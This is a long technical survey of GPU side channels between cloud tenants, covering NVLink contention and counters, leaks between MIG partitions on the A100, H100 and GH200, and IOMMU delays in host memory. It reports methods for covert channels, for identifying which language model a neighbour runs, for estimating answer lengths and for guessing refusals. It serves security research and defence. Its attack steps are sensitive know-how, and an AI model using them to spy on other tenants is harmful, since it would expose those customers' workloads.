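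As a rough estimate, suppose each of those exchanges involves 4,096 two-byte numbers per token. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is about 8 MB, which would take about 330 microseconds at 25 GB per second, the speed of one V100 link in one direction. The spy's slower copies take about 45 microseconds each, so it would get about seven readings during the exchange. When the model generates its answer for one user, it processes one token at a time, and each exchange would last only about a third of a microsecond. The spy might therefore notice a long prompt but miss the individual exchanges that follow. It could still detect a server generating answers for many users at once, because each exchange would be larger.

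Coarser clocks would make single copies harder to time. A copy took about 40,000 cycles longer on a busy link than on an idle one, or 27 microseconds at 1.5 gigahertz, so a clock with steps of 0.1 milliseconds would often miss the difference. But the spy could time a long series of copies instead, and the delays would add up. It would get less detail this way, but might still recognise a program that uses the link heavily for several seconds.

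### Reading the link's own counters

*NVBleed*, the larger study that followed in 2025, examined both contention and a leak through NVLink's performance counters, which show how much data crosses each link. The researchers found that a spy could read these counters, so it doesn't have to create its own traffic and infer the victim's activity from delays.

The researchers worked on a DGX-1 with P100 GPUs and on a Google Cloud server with eight V100s. They built two covert channels, ContenLink and LeakyCounterLink, one from each leak. ContenLink, the contention channel, reached 70.59 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.78 percent. That is faster than the channel in *Beyond the Bridge* but about 450 times slower than the one through the L2 cache.

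The most accurate result in *NVBleed* came from reading the counters repeatedly. The spy was 97.8 percent accurate at identifying which of 18 applications was running, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. The applications included scientific programs and deep learning. This is a harder test than the one in *Spy in the GPU-box*, which used six programs, but it is still fingerprinting.

The spy and victim in that test ran in the same virtual machine, so the result applies to colleagues who share a rented server, or to a compromised program running beside a sensitive one. It doesn't show that one cloud customer can spy on another.

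A second test targeted Blender, a 3D graphics program that can split its work across several GPUs. The spy tried to identify which character Blender was drawing, which would reveal something about the victim's input, not just which program was running. The researchers then put the spy and the victim in different virtual machines on Google Cloud, and the attack still achieved F1 scores above 88 percent.

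The Google Cloud result matters most to customers who rent only some of a server's GPUs. Separate virtual machines should prevent the attack in *Spy in the GPU-box*, because a spy that has no access to the victim's GPU can't store data there. In the Blender test, this separation didn't hide all traffic on the link. The 97.8 percent result came from a different configuration, so the test doesn't show that a spy in another virtual machine could identify a neural network.

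The two leaks also need different remedies. As on a single GPU, restricting the counters would not remove the contention. To do that, an operator would have to keep tenants from sharing links or give each a fixed share of the bandwidth. Encrypting NVLink, as NVIDIA's confidential mode can do on newer GPUs, hides the data but may not hide how long a transfer takes.

### Why partitioning one GPU doesn't solve the problem

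The first reports on *Spy in the GPU-box* were fairly reassuring. Vumetric's *Nvidia DGX systems prone to side channel, covert attacks* (2022), a summary of press coverage, said the problem was most pressing for servers older than NVIDIA's Ampere generation and noted that the major cloud providers had already moved to Ampere. No response from NVIDIA appears in either version of the paper or in SecurityWeek's *Academics Devise Side-Channel Attack Targeting Multi-GPU Systems*.

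A customer whose network needs several linked GPUs can't rely on MIG, which NVIDIA introduced with Ampere, to protect it. In 2022, Dutta and colleagues mentioned MIG as a possible basis for a defence and pointed out that the older servers lacked it. After examining it more closely for the 2023 version, they concluded that MIG didn't support systems of linked GPUs and that, even if it did, it couldn't separate memory accesses that arrive from another GPU over NVLink.

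The move to Ampere was also incomplete, since *NVBleed* ran experiments on V100s rented from Google Cloud. None of the three studies tested these attacks on Ampere or a later generation, so they don't show whether newer GPUs are safer.

Dutta and colleagues considered preventing programs from storing data on other GPUs, which would stop their attack. They rejected this as impractical because many multi-GPU programs depend on storing data that way. They suggested instead that an operator could watch for unusual traffic on the links. A spy using Prime+Probe makes many small reads, which would stand out more if ordinary programs moved their data in larger pieces.

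### Whether strangers share NVLink

These attacks are a threat when users who don't trust each other share NVLink. If one customer rents every GPU in a server, no other customer shares the link. In the Google Cloud configuration in the Blender test, virtual machines did share it, and it leaked information between them. Users also often share it in university and laboratory clusters, where many people may run programs on one server under the same operating system. Those users are the most exposed to the Prime+Probe attack, because each may be able to store data on every GPU.

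Newer servers complicate the question because their GPUs communicate through switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of language models running on Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, describes a server with eight B300 GPUs connected by two NVSwitch chips. The operator can divide the GPUs into partitions of one, two, four or eight, and host software sets up the partitions before a tenant's virtual machine starts. Two tenants with four GPUs each could therefore have separate partitions but send their traffic through the same two switches.

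Because of this feature, we can no longer assume that tenants on current hardware don't share NVLink. They might have separate GPUs and separate links but still share the switches. The feature doesn't prove that cloud providers rent such partitions to unrelated customers.

A correctly configured partition should stop a spy from storing data on another tenant's GPU, and so from using Prime+Probe on its cache. Contention might still leak information if heavy traffic from one partition can delay another's inside a switch, but nobody appears to have published a test of this. A spy could measure such delays by timing copies between its own GPUs while a neighbouring partition is busy, much as the *Beyond the Bridge* spy did on two V100s.

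Customers could avoid the link by renting GPUs without NVLink, but Song and colleagues showed that these GPUs can still leak information through the host memory they share.

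## Leaks between hardware partitions of one GPU

NVIDIA recommends MIG for very sensitive work, and it blocks most of the attacks described so far. For example, Gu and colleagues confirmed on an H100 that programs in different partitions can't push each other's data out of the L2 cache. But the partitions still share one chip, and often one driver. Since 2023, researchers have found several components that MIG doesn't divide and have used them to spy on one partition from another.

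### What MIG divides

Each partition has its own SMs, its own share of the L2 cache and device memory, its own memory controllers, and its own ports on the crossbar, the network that connects the SMs to the cache. In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues say that each partition also has its own engines for copying data and for processing video and images. They found side channels in the video and image engines, but only under MPS, where all programs share those engines.

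However, all partitions on an A30 or A100 share the third level of its three-level TLB, which stores address translations. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) reported this in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, along with what they believed to be the first attack on MIG. According to *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), sharing improves performance by letting the GPU give more entries to whichever partition needs them.

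Ordinary programs rarely use the shared third level, because once they have started, they find nearly all their translations in the second. That level has 2,048 entries that each cover 32 MB, or 64 GB in total. In a covert channel, the sender repeatedly reads 11 pages whose translations compete for eight places in the second level, which forces some of them down to the third. The receiver does the same in its own partition. Its reads normally take less than 850 cycles, but they take more than 1,250 if the sender has just displaced its translations.

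The researchers tested this channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG partitions. They opened several accounts and got them placed on the same A100. The channel carried 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8 percent of bits correct, and 25 kilobits per second while the sending tenant was also training a ResNet-50.

The evidence for spying on an unwilling victim is weaker. In a preliminary test, the team identified which of six machine learning frameworks was running in another partition with 100 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Knowing the framework reveals little about the network, though. Programs also seldom use the third level after they start, so a spy that arrives later may learn nothing.

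All partitions also share the PCI Express link to the host. Miao and colleagues divided an A100 into seven partitions and timed copies from CPU memory to one of them. Copy time increased roughly in proportion to the number of partitions copying at once. A covert channel based on this delay carried 6.8 kilobits per second with 3.3 percent of bits wrong.

They then tried to identify a language model running in another partition. The victim used weight offloading, which keeps some of a model's weights in CPU memory and sends them to the GPU when needed. Every 20 milliseconds, the spy queried the driver for the amount of traffic on the CPU-GPU link, a query any user can make. It picked the right model from a list of 12 in 93.75 percent of tests, compared with 8 percent for random guessing.

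The attack depends on offloading, because a model that stays in GPU memory uses the link very little after it loads. The 12 candidates were small models such as BERT and GPT-2, which would normally fit in a partition without offloading. Larger models are more likely to need offloading, but the team did not test any.

### How the GH200 moves data into GPU memory

NVIDIA's GH200 connects a 72-core Arm processor to a Hopper GPU over a 900 GB/s link. The GPU can read CPU memory directly over this link, which is useful for models or KV caches that don't fit in GPU memory. Reading GPU memory is faster, so the GH200 automatically moves frequently used data there. *PAGE404*, published in October 2026 and accepted to the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes two ways this automatic movement leaks information between partitions.

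Nazaraliyev and colleagues worked out the process by timing reads and modifying NVIDIA's open-source driver:

1. A kernel reads data from CPU memory, and the GPU assigns an access counter to the surrounding 2 MB of physical memory.
2. Each further read of that region adds one to the counter. At 256, the default threshold, the GPU writes a notification and interrupts the CPU.
3. The driver reads the notification and has the GPU copy the most recently read 64 KB page into its own memory.
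4. The driver clears the counter and checks for more notifications.

No program can read these access counters, unlike the performance counters described earlier. But a program can tell that a page has moved because reading it becomes faster.

The GPU has a limited number of access counters. In a test of whether partitions share them, one program read a page 254 times and stopped. A program in another partition then read a varying number of its own pages, after which the first program read its page two more times. If the first program's counter was intact, the page moved. If the GPU had reassigned the counter, the count restarted and the page did not move.

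With about 360 to 380 competing pages, the first program's page usually stopped moving. The result was the same whether the programs ran in separate partitions or shared an undivided GPU, so MIG does not divide the counters. Further tests showed 256 counters, in eight sets of 32. The team needed more than 256 competing pages partly because pages in the same 2 MB region share a counter.

The partitions also share the host's driver, which handles page migrations for all of them. The researchers built a separate attack on each shared component.

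### Spying through lost counters

In the eviction leak, the spy reads one of its pages almost enough times to reach the threshold, waits, and then makes the remaining reads. If the page does not move, another program has probably displaced the spy's counter by using enough memory that maps to the same set of counters. The spy repeats this across all eight sets to record when the victim used each one.

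The ten programs that the spy told apart with 94 percent accuracy came from Polybench, a collection of standard calculations. The spy recorded each program for 50 seconds from another partition, taking about 2,000 readings per second from each set.

The researchers had to change the ten programs to keep their data in ordinary CPU memory for this attack to work. CUDA programs usually request GPU memory directly, and data already there doesn't need an access counter. The attack would therefore reveal little about an unmodified neural network that fits in GPU memory. It could expose a language model that keeps part of its KV cache in CPU memory, but the researchers didn't use the eviction leak on a neural network.

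A more precise version may be possible because a counter covers 2 MB of physical memory and a page is only 64 KB, so a spy's page and a victim's page could share a counter. If the spy reads its page 200 times, lets the victim run, and finds that the page moves after 16 more reads, the victim must have made about 40 reads. Nazaraliyev and colleagues say this method could count a victim's reads to within 5 percent, but they present it as a future attack. The spy would also need a page in the same 2 MB region as the victim's, and an ordinary program can't choose its physical addresses.

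The counters also keep their values when a program exits, as long as another program is still using the GPU. In one test, a program read a page 128 times and exited. When it restarted and read the same page another 128 times, the page moved. The driver clears all the counters only when a program starts on an otherwise idle GPU.

### Spying through a busy driver

In the delay leak, the spy reads a page until the read count reaches the threshold, then measures how long the driver takes to move the page. On an idle system, the spy can make about 20 to 30 more reads before the page moves. The wait is longer if the driver is busy with another tenant's request, such as allocating memory, handling a page fault or launching a kernel. This leak does not depend on counters being displaced.

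Every GPU program uses the driver, so the victim can still leave a trace even if it keeps all its data in GPU memory. This makes the delay leak more relevant to neural networks than the eviction leak, although the attacker learns only when the victim uses the driver, not which memory it reads.

The spy can use each page only once, because afterwards the page is in GPU memory. It also skips every other page so that the driver doesn't move several together. Each measurement therefore uses up 128 KB, and the longest recordings, with about 737,000 measurements, need roughly 90 GB of CPU memory. Giving each container much less memory might limit the spy to shorter or less detailed recordings.

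The team tested both leaks with the spy and victim in separate partitions:

| Victim | Leak | Programs on the list | Accuracy of guessing | Accuracy of the spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA programs changed to use CPU memory | Eviction | 10 | 10% | 94% |
| NVIDIA sample programs | Delay | 25 | 4% | 94% |
| Programs that run only on the CPU | Delay | 25 | 4% | 89% |
| Language models | Delay | 20 | 5% | 94% |
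| Language models, with the classifier trained at another cloud provider | Delay | 20 | 5% | 72% |

The result for CPU programs is surprising because those victims don't use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute it to a lock that the driver needs before it can move a page. The lock protects a process's memory map, the list of memory regions that the process uses. But in Linux each process has its own memory-map lock, so this doesn't fully explain how the victim could delay the spy. The two may be competing for the operating system in some other way.

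The team recorded each of 20 candidate language models 100 times, for 48 seconds each time. They included Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and several older models, and the largest had about three billion parameters. These are far smaller than the models that usually need a data-centre GPU, but a provider might well put a small model in a partition, so the choice isn't unrealistic.

The 72 percent result is the better guide to a real attack. The team trained the classifier on a GH200 from CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on one from the commercial provider Lambda, which ran different versions of the driver and CUDA. An attacker could therefore train a classifier on one machine and identify most of the models on another. InferNet's accuracy fell to a similar level when it was moved between two types of GPU, though it chose from a longer list of models.

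The classifier in the test between providers relied mainly on the burst of activity when a model loads. As with free-memory readings, a spy that starts after the model loads would miss this burst, but it might observe another when the server restarts or switches models.

Both leaks also worked as covert channels. The eviction channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5 percent of bits wrong, or 15,500 with about 5 percent wrong when it used two sets of counters. The delay channel carried 8,100 bits per second with 4 percent wrong, but it worked in only about half of runs because the sender couldn't fully control how busy the driver was. An attacker has no more control over a victim's activity, but in the fingerprinting experiments a classifier could still recognise that activity from a long recording.

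### Estimating the length of an answer

The delay leak can also reveal roughly how much text a model processes, because the spy can estimate the number of tokens from how long a run takes. Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested this on one model, Gemma 3 1B, with 20 prompts. Their estimates of total input and output tokens were off by 4.6 on average.

The totals in the test ranged from 23 to 146 tokens. Always guessing the average, about 79, would give an error of about 46 tokens, and the spy's error was 90 percent smaller. But the spy already knew which model was running, and the model handled only one prompt at a time.

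The victim was also unusually slow. The shortest answer had 9 tokens and took 1.33 seconds, while one with 128 tokens took 39.38 seconds. Each extra token therefore took about a third of a second:

(39.38 − 1.33) ÷ (128 − 9) = 0.32 seconds per token

At that speed, an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to about 1.5 seconds. If a server generated 100 tokens per second and the spy's timing error stayed the same, the estimate would be wrong by about 150 tokens. The timing error might shrink on a faster server, but the experiment doesn't show this.

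A bigger difficulty is that the spy recognised the end of an answer by the driver activity when the victim's program shut down. This works for a program that exits after answering one prompt. A language-model server normally stays running between requests, so the spy would need another sign that an answer had ended.

### Kernel launches visible through the divided cache

Gu and colleagues found a leak that could avoid some of these limits. It works on the H100, which has a newer version of MIG than the A100, and involves the L2 cache, which MIG does divide.

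The leak comes from memory barriers, instructions that make a program's earlier reads and writes finish before later ones begin. The team ran a simple counting loop in one partition and used NVIDIA's profiler to record its cache requests. The profiler counted about 1,000 barrier requests when the other partition was idle and about 42,000 when a program there launched kernels continuously, although the counting loop hadn't changed. The team concluded that a barrier in one partition triggers work in every partition's L2 cache.

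An ordinary tenant usually can't use the profiler, so the researchers looked for an effect on timing. They found that one type of read instruction took about 0.7 percent longer while a neighbour was launching kernels, or about 11 cycles on a read of roughly 1,600 cycles. The spy could detect such a small difference because it averaged the time across about 12,000 threads and this type of read normally takes a very consistent time.

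Different language models launch kernels in different patterns, and Gu and colleagues used these patterns to identify the model in another partition. The patterns also change when a model finishes reading a prompt and starts generating an answer. The team estimated the number of input and output tokens from how long each stage lasted.

Unlike the attacks in *PAGE404*, this one needs neither automatic page migration nor a GH200. It also tracks kernel launches while the model is running, so the victim doesn't have to shut down after each answer. It is therefore probably a greater concern for ordinary data-centre GPUs. AMD's MI300X can be partitioned in a similar way, but the researchers had no access to one for testing.

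### NVIDIA's responses

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings in *PAGE404* but said it did not consider them a security issue. Its reasons were that the leakage is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink.

The leakage is coarse, and the team did not recover a model's layers, its weights or any of its text. But if the model is public, an attacker may need only its name. The length of an answer can also be sensitive, though there is only weak evidence that the spy could measure it on a real server.

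Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply to NVIDIA's argument about NVLink that the spy and victim don't need to share an NVLink connection between GPUs, because the leaks come from the access counters and the driver. They add that tenants on separate GH200 modules in one system could still affect each other through the driver, but they don't report an experiment on this.

A better argument for NVIDIA would be that few unrelated customers share a GH200 this way. The researchers ran both the spy and the victim themselves. Zhang and colleagues had shown that a commercial cloud placed separate accounts on one A100, but providers may not do the same with the GH200, which is more expensive and has a different processor.

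NVIDIA's responses to the other reports say less about how it rates the risk:

| Shared component | GPU in the experiments | NVIDIA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Third-level TLB (Zhang and colleagues) | A30, A100 | Opened a ticket after the October 2022 report, with no update by publication |
| PCI Express bandwidth (Miao and colleagues) | A100 | Acknowledged receipt in 2024 |
| Barriers in the L2 cache (Gu and colleagues) | H100 | Acknowledged the report and asked for a three-month delay before publication |
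| Access counters and driver (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | GH200 | Did not consider it a security issue |

### Dividing the remaining parts

The most direct remedy for the eviction leak is to give each partition its own access counters, which would require a hardware change. With seven partitions, each would have about 36 of the 256 counters, enough to cover only 72 MB of CPU memory at a time, compared with 512 MB for the whole GPU. The GPU might therefore stop tracking frequently used data more often.

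PCI Express has a similar trade-off. Miao and colleagues suggest giving each partition a fixed share of the link, but then a partition copying a large model could not use its neighbours' spare bandwidth. If all seven partitions had equal shares, a copy that takes one second on an otherwise idle link would take seven seconds. They suggest that shaping the traffic dynamically might reduce this slowdown, but leave that for future work.

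Separating the driver is harder, because NVIDIA doesn't support vGPU on the GH200. Even if it did, a manager on the host would still coordinate the tenants' guest drivers, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues warn that delays in that manager might leak the same information. They also cite *MIGraine* (2026), which found that page faults leaked information between MIG partitions even when each partition was a separate vGPU. The TLB attack by Jin and colleagues had already shown that vGPUs without MIG can leak information between virtual machines.

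An operator could try to detect the spy instead. Existing detectors look for unusual readings in performance counters, but MIG separates most of these by partition, so a detector in the victim's partition would probably miss a spy in another. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest monitoring all partitions from the host, but did not build a detector that does this. Such a detector might be able to flag a program that repeatedly moves pages without using their contents.

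For now, a customer with a sensitive model is safer with a whole GPU than with a partition, because a whole GPU removes the shared TLB, access counters and cache barriers. The customer needs a separate virtual machine with its own driver too, because containers on different GPUs in one server can still share the host's driver. Even with both steps, the host memory remains shared, and Song and colleagues used it to spy from another GPU. NVIDIA intends MIG to work with its confidential computing mode, but had released no driver that supported both when Gu and colleagues wrote their paper.

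## Output length and refusals inferred through shared host memory

Song and colleagues' spy program timed its own GPU's reads from its own buffer in host memory. It used small delays in these reads to estimate the length of a language model's answers on another GPU and to guess which requests the model had refused. The attack requires neither NVLink nor access to the victim's GPU, but it works only if the victim writes to host memory almost continuously, as can happen when a model is too large for its GPU.

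### How a GPU reaches host memory

A GPU can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write host memory without the CPU copying each byte. Programs usually reserve pinned memory for this, which the operating system keeps in place while the GPU uses it. A GPU kernel can read its own program's pinned memory over PCI Express, but pinning doesn't give it access to another program's.

An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) checks these accesses. It translates each address the GPU uses into a physical address and blocks access to memory the GPU has no permission to use. The IOMMU finds the translations in multi-level page tables in host memory. This lookup, called a page-table walk, typically requires reading four entries, according to *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking*.

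The IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache called the IOTLB (input/output translation lookaside buffer) to avoid repeating page-table walks. *Understanding Host Interconnect Congestion* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) reports that a translation takes a few nanoseconds if it is in the IOTLB, and between a few hundred nanoseconds and a microsecond if it is not. The IOTLBs in the servers studied had 128 entries, and misses rose suddenly once a network card used more than 128 pages.

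An earlier attack, *IOTLB-SC* (Tiemann, Weissman et al., 2022), used a programmable accelerator card to spy on a GPU that shared its IOTLB. The two GPUs in Song's workstation have separate IOMMUs, so they don't share an IOTLB. But the same memory controller handles access to both sets of page tables and both programs' buffers. If the victim's GPU writes to many different pages, its IOMMU has to read many page-table entries, and those reads can delay the spy's reads.

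### Why the number of pages matters

Each item in the spy's buffer contains the location of the next, so the GPU has to finish one read before it can start another. The spy times a series of these reads with the GPU's built-in timer. On an idle system, each read took roughly 850 to 870 nanoseconds.

To find out what causes delays, the team had a test program on the other GPU write to host memory at a fixed 4 GB per second. When the program spread its writes over a large region instead of reusing a small one, the spy's median read time rose by 80 nanoseconds. The readings separated the two cases with an AUC (area under the curve) of 1.000 in all five runs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reading from one case is higher than a randomly chosen reading from the other:

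AUC = P(reading with large region > reading with small region)

Suppose the readings are 950 and 960 nanoseconds with the large region, and 870 and 955 with the small one. The large-region reading is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means the readings don't help tell the two regions apart, and 1.000 means the two sets of readings don't overlap.

Both test programs moved the same amount of data per second, so bandwidth can't explain the difference. A program that keeps writing to the same few pages can reuse the translations in the IOTLB, while one that writes to thousands of pages causes many more page-table walks. The delay grew with the number of distinct pages and levelled off when the region reached about 24 MiB.

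It isn't clear why the delay levelled off at 24 MiB. A region of that size needs 6,144 translations with 4 KiB pages and 12 with 2 MiB pages. An IOTLB with 128 entries would cover 0.5 MiB with the smaller pages and 256 MiB with the larger ones, and neither figure matches 24 MiB. The processor can also cache page-table entries, so the delay may depend on how often a page-table walk has to read from main memory.

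Song and colleagues summarise the effect with a formula:

delay ≈ k × bandwidth × f(region size)

Here k is a constant, and f rises from near zero for a tiny region to a maximum for a large one. Each extra GB per second of bandwidth added about 1 nanosecond to the delay with an 8 MiB region and 3.8 nanoseconds with a 128 MiB region. The formula is only a rough guide, because the measured delay was not proportional to bandwidth. At 3.8 nanoseconds per GB per second, a proportional delay would be about 15 nanoseconds at 4 GB per second, but the measured delay with a large region was 80 nanoseconds.

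The delay also depends on the direction of the traffic. It reached 83 nanoseconds when the other GPU wrote to host memory, but stayed within 3 nanoseconds of normal when that GPU read from it. This makes a real language model much harder to detect than the test program. In one measurement, a model with some of its weights in host memory read about 8 GB per second, wrote only about 1 GB per second, and delayed the spy's reads by about 6 nanoseconds.

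### Two tests of the explanation

The team switched the workstation's IOMMU off and on again to see whether the signal depended on it. With the IOMMU on, writes to a large region delayed the spy's reads by 70 to 79 nanoseconds compared with an idle victim. With it off, the delay disappeared and the AUC fell to 0.57. The delay returned when the team switched the IOMMU back on, so an unrelated change in the machine is unlikely to have been responsible.

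This shows that the signal depends on the IOMMU, but not that page-table walks cause it. Switching the IOMMU off can also change other parts of the path to memory, such as the physical addresses in use, and Song and colleagues could not observe the walks directly. They suggest a further test with the IOMMU on but set to pass addresses through without translating them. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025) provide some independent support in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*. They found that contention in the IOMMU of an Arm board made small transfers take up to 1.79 times as long, although the devices they tested shared translation hardware.

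The second test used a server with two processor sockets, each with its own memory controller. The spy's median read time rose by 336 nanoseconds when it shared a controller with the victim and by 0.3 nanoseconds when it used a different one. The result was similar with the spy on the other socket, so the victim was clearly active in both cases. On this server, the attack therefore works only if the spy and victim share a memory controller.

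The team didn't administer the server, so they couldn't switch off its IOMMU. They therefore showed on one machine that the signal depends on the IOMMU, and on another that it depends on the memory controller. The delay was also about four times as large on the server, and some of the server's delay may have a different cause.

Song and colleagues detected the signal between separate processes, containers and user accounts. They did not test separate virtual machines, but the channel might work there too, because virtual machines can share a memory controller. Copies that passed through a staging buffer in host memory produced no signal. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode uses such buffers, so this result may apply to it.

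### From duration to length

The length of an answer can reveal something about its content. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes a language model that labels the sentiment of a text. Different labels took different numbers of tokens, so an attacker could infer the label from the token count or the response time.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues had estimated text length from driver delays on the GH200. Song's spy uses delays in host memory instead:

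1. It compares each new reading with its own recent readings. This is necessary because the normal read time drifts by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, far more than a real language model changes it.
2. It treats a sustained rise as the start of an answer and a return to normal as the end.
3. It converts the time between them into tokens, using a relationship learned from an earlier run of the victim's model.

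One of the team's victims generated 3.06 tokens per second, so if the spy detected activity for 20 seconds, it would estimate an answer of about 61 tokens. An error of one second would change that estimate by only about three tokens, but the same error would matter far more on a faster server, as on the GH200.

The team measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the spy's estimates with the order of the true lengths. For n answers with no ties, it is:

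ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A perfect order scores 1, and a random order scores about 0. If the spy ranks five answers correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the sum is 2 and the score is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. The score doesn't show how many tokens the estimates are off by, so a spy that estimated every answer at twice its real length would still score 1.

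Song and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 across five models. The correlation was between 0.95 and 0.998 for three versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), 0.997 for Mistral-7B, and 0.959 for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures include only runs in which the spy correctly separated one answer from the next.

The researchers also set the length of each answer in advance. When they instead let answers end naturally, with a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. About two-thirds of those answers reached the limit. This test is more realistic, though a real service would usually allow longer answers, which might be easier to tell apart.

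Song and colleagues also had the spy use the delays to sort answers into short, medium and long. A much simpler measure of how busy the victim was did equally well on most models, and the timing method was better only on Llama. The timing method therefore failed a success criterion they had set in advance. The experiments show that the delays reveal answer length, but Song and colleagues don't claim that their method is better than a simpler measure of activity.

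### From length to refusal

Many language models refuse a request in a sentence or two but answer an acceptable one at length. The spy can therefore label any period of activity shorter than a chosen cutoff as a refusal. If the guess is correct, the spy learns that another customer sent a request the model treated as breaking its rules, but not what the request was about.

The team used balanced accuracy because refusals may be rare. If a model refuses 10 of 100 requests, a spy that always guesses "answered" is right 90 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50 percent.

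| Victim | Separate runs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1 | 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 3 | 0.65 and 0.82; the third run failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | About 0.5 in one run; two runs failed |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | No usable difference in length |

The best score, 0.955, comes from one run of the smallest model with 44 prompts. If the model refused half of the prompts, the spy was wrong about only two of the 44.

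Even at this accuracy, many of the responses the spy labels as refusals would actually be answers if the service rarely refuses. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 1,000 requests, and the spy labels 95.5 percent of both refusals and answers correctly. It would find about 48 of the refusals but would also label about 43 answers as refusals, so nearly half of its refusal labels would be wrong. The spy would mislabel even more answers on a service that gives many brief ones.

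Mistral-7B refused only 2 of 22 prompts meant to cause refusals and answered the others at full length, so the spy had almost no refusals to detect. Llama's refusals were 90 to 120 seconds shorter than its answers, which should have made them easy to recognise, but the spy failed to separate the requests in two runs and did no better than guessing in the third.

### When the attack fails

The spy must work out where each answer starts and ends before it can estimate anything. The team counted a run as a failure if the spy matched fewer than half of the requests, or detected more than twice as many answers as there were. By this standard, the attack succeeded in six of nine new runs across the three larger models. With so few runs, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 30 and 93 percent.

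The attack also needs requests to arrive one at a time. The spy could separate them if they were at least a couple of seconds apart, but not if the gap was a second or less. With two answers in progress at once, it counted only two periods of activity across 60 requests. Commercial servers usually handle many requests together, so this may be the attack's most serious practical limit.

The attack also needs host memory to be busy. On an otherwise idle host, the spy detected none of 30 periods of activity. When the attacker added its own load, the spy detected all 30, and its length estimates had a correlation of 0.996 with the actual lengths. The timing reads didn't slow the victim down, but the extra load uses the attacker's resources, and an operator might notice it.

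The attack's main requirement is that the victim keeps writing to host memory. The models in the successful tests kept some of their weights there, an arrangement called CPU offloading. The attack also worked on SGLang, a program for serving language models, when SGLang used its own form of offloading and wrote about 6 GB per second. But one model with seven billion parameters ran so slowly on the workstation, at about 1.3 seconds per token, that its writes were too spread out to detect.

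The researchers also tried to detect vLLM running with LMCache, an add-on that stores the KV cache in host memory. They tested it with many reused prompts, with entirely new prompts, with 48 requests at a time, and with very little space for the cache. The AUC was between 0.495 and 0.497 every time, so the spy did no better than chance.

The server wrote up to 8.47 GB per second, but in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with pauses between them. To see whether the pauses mattered, the team wrote test data at 50 GB per second. The AUC was 0.85 for continuous writes and 0.54 for similar bursts, but the bursts also moved much less data overall. When both kinds of writes averaged 8 GB per second, the AUCs were 0.57 and 0.54, too close to show that the pauses alone hide the server.

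In a separate test, the researchers found no leak when average writes were below about 2 GB per second. That limit depends on the machine, because on the workstation they had detected models that wrote only 0.5 to 1 GB per second.

Newer versions of vLLM handle offloading differently from version 0.9.2, which the team tested. Version 0.12 increased the size of each copied block from 32 KB to 2 MB for Llama-3.1-8B (Ozeri and Harnik, *Inside vLLM’s New KV Offloading Connector*). Larger blocks copy more efficiently, so each burst may be shorter and harder to detect. However, a system available since version 0.22 passes all offloaded data through host memory, even if its destination is a disk or another server (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM*, 2026). This could increase the amount of data that GPUs write to host memory.

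At 128 KiB of KV cache per token, a server running Llama-3.1-8B would have to offload about 15,000 new tokens per second to write 2 GB per second. It is unlikely to generate text that quickly for one user, but processing long prompts also fills the cache and is much faster. A server that steadily receives long prompts might write enough to be detectable. Nobody appears to have tested the attack on these newer versions.

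### Two defences and their costs

Song and colleagues tested a defence they call footprint flattening. A program that normally writes to a small region of memory also writes to extra pages as padding, so that it looks like one that uses a large region. They retrained the spy after adding the padding so that it could adapt. Its balanced accuracy in telling the two cases apart fell from 0.96 without the defence to 0.70 with 64 MiB of padding and 0.47 with 256 MiB, which is no better than guessing.

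The victim has to keep 256 MiB of host memory in use, and writing to it takes up bandwidth. The team didn't measure how much this would slow down a real server or how much energy it would use, and they don't claim that the overhead is low.

The test also doesn't show that padding would hide an answer's length, because the spy estimates length from how long the writes continue, not from how many pages they cover. To hide it, the victim would probably have to keep making the extra writes between answers.

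The other defence is to put customers who don't trust each other on separate memory controllers. This should stop both attacks, because it reduced the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3 in the two-socket test. The operator has to keep each customer's GPU and host memory on the same socket.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. The server in this test had six GPUs but only two sockets, so it could keep only two customers apart instead of six. A single-socket machine like the workstation could not use this defence. Programs may also run more slowly if they use memory on the other socket, but the team didn't measure this.

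Larger pages might solve this with less overhead, because a 256 MiB region needs 65,536 translations with 4 KiB pages but only 128 with 2 MiB pages. Agarwal and colleagues found that network traffic slowed more when they disabled large pages, which suggests that large pages reduce the number of page-table walks. Song and colleagues tried large pages and saw no change in the delay, but they couldn't confirm that the IOMMU was using the larger size.

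Song and colleagues say they plan to report the channel to hardware and cloud vendors, so their paper includes no vendor response.

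## Power, temperature and clock readings

Song's spy lost track of models that rarely wrote to host memory. But every model uses power, and NVIDIA's driver normally lets any user read the GPU's power draw, temperature and clock speed. A spy can collect these readings with ordinary software. An attacker with probes or antennas could measure far more finely, but would need physical access.

### Why power and clock speed depend on the model

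A chip uses power whenever its circuits switch between 0 and 1. A common approximation is:

switching power ≈ activity × voltage² × clock frequency

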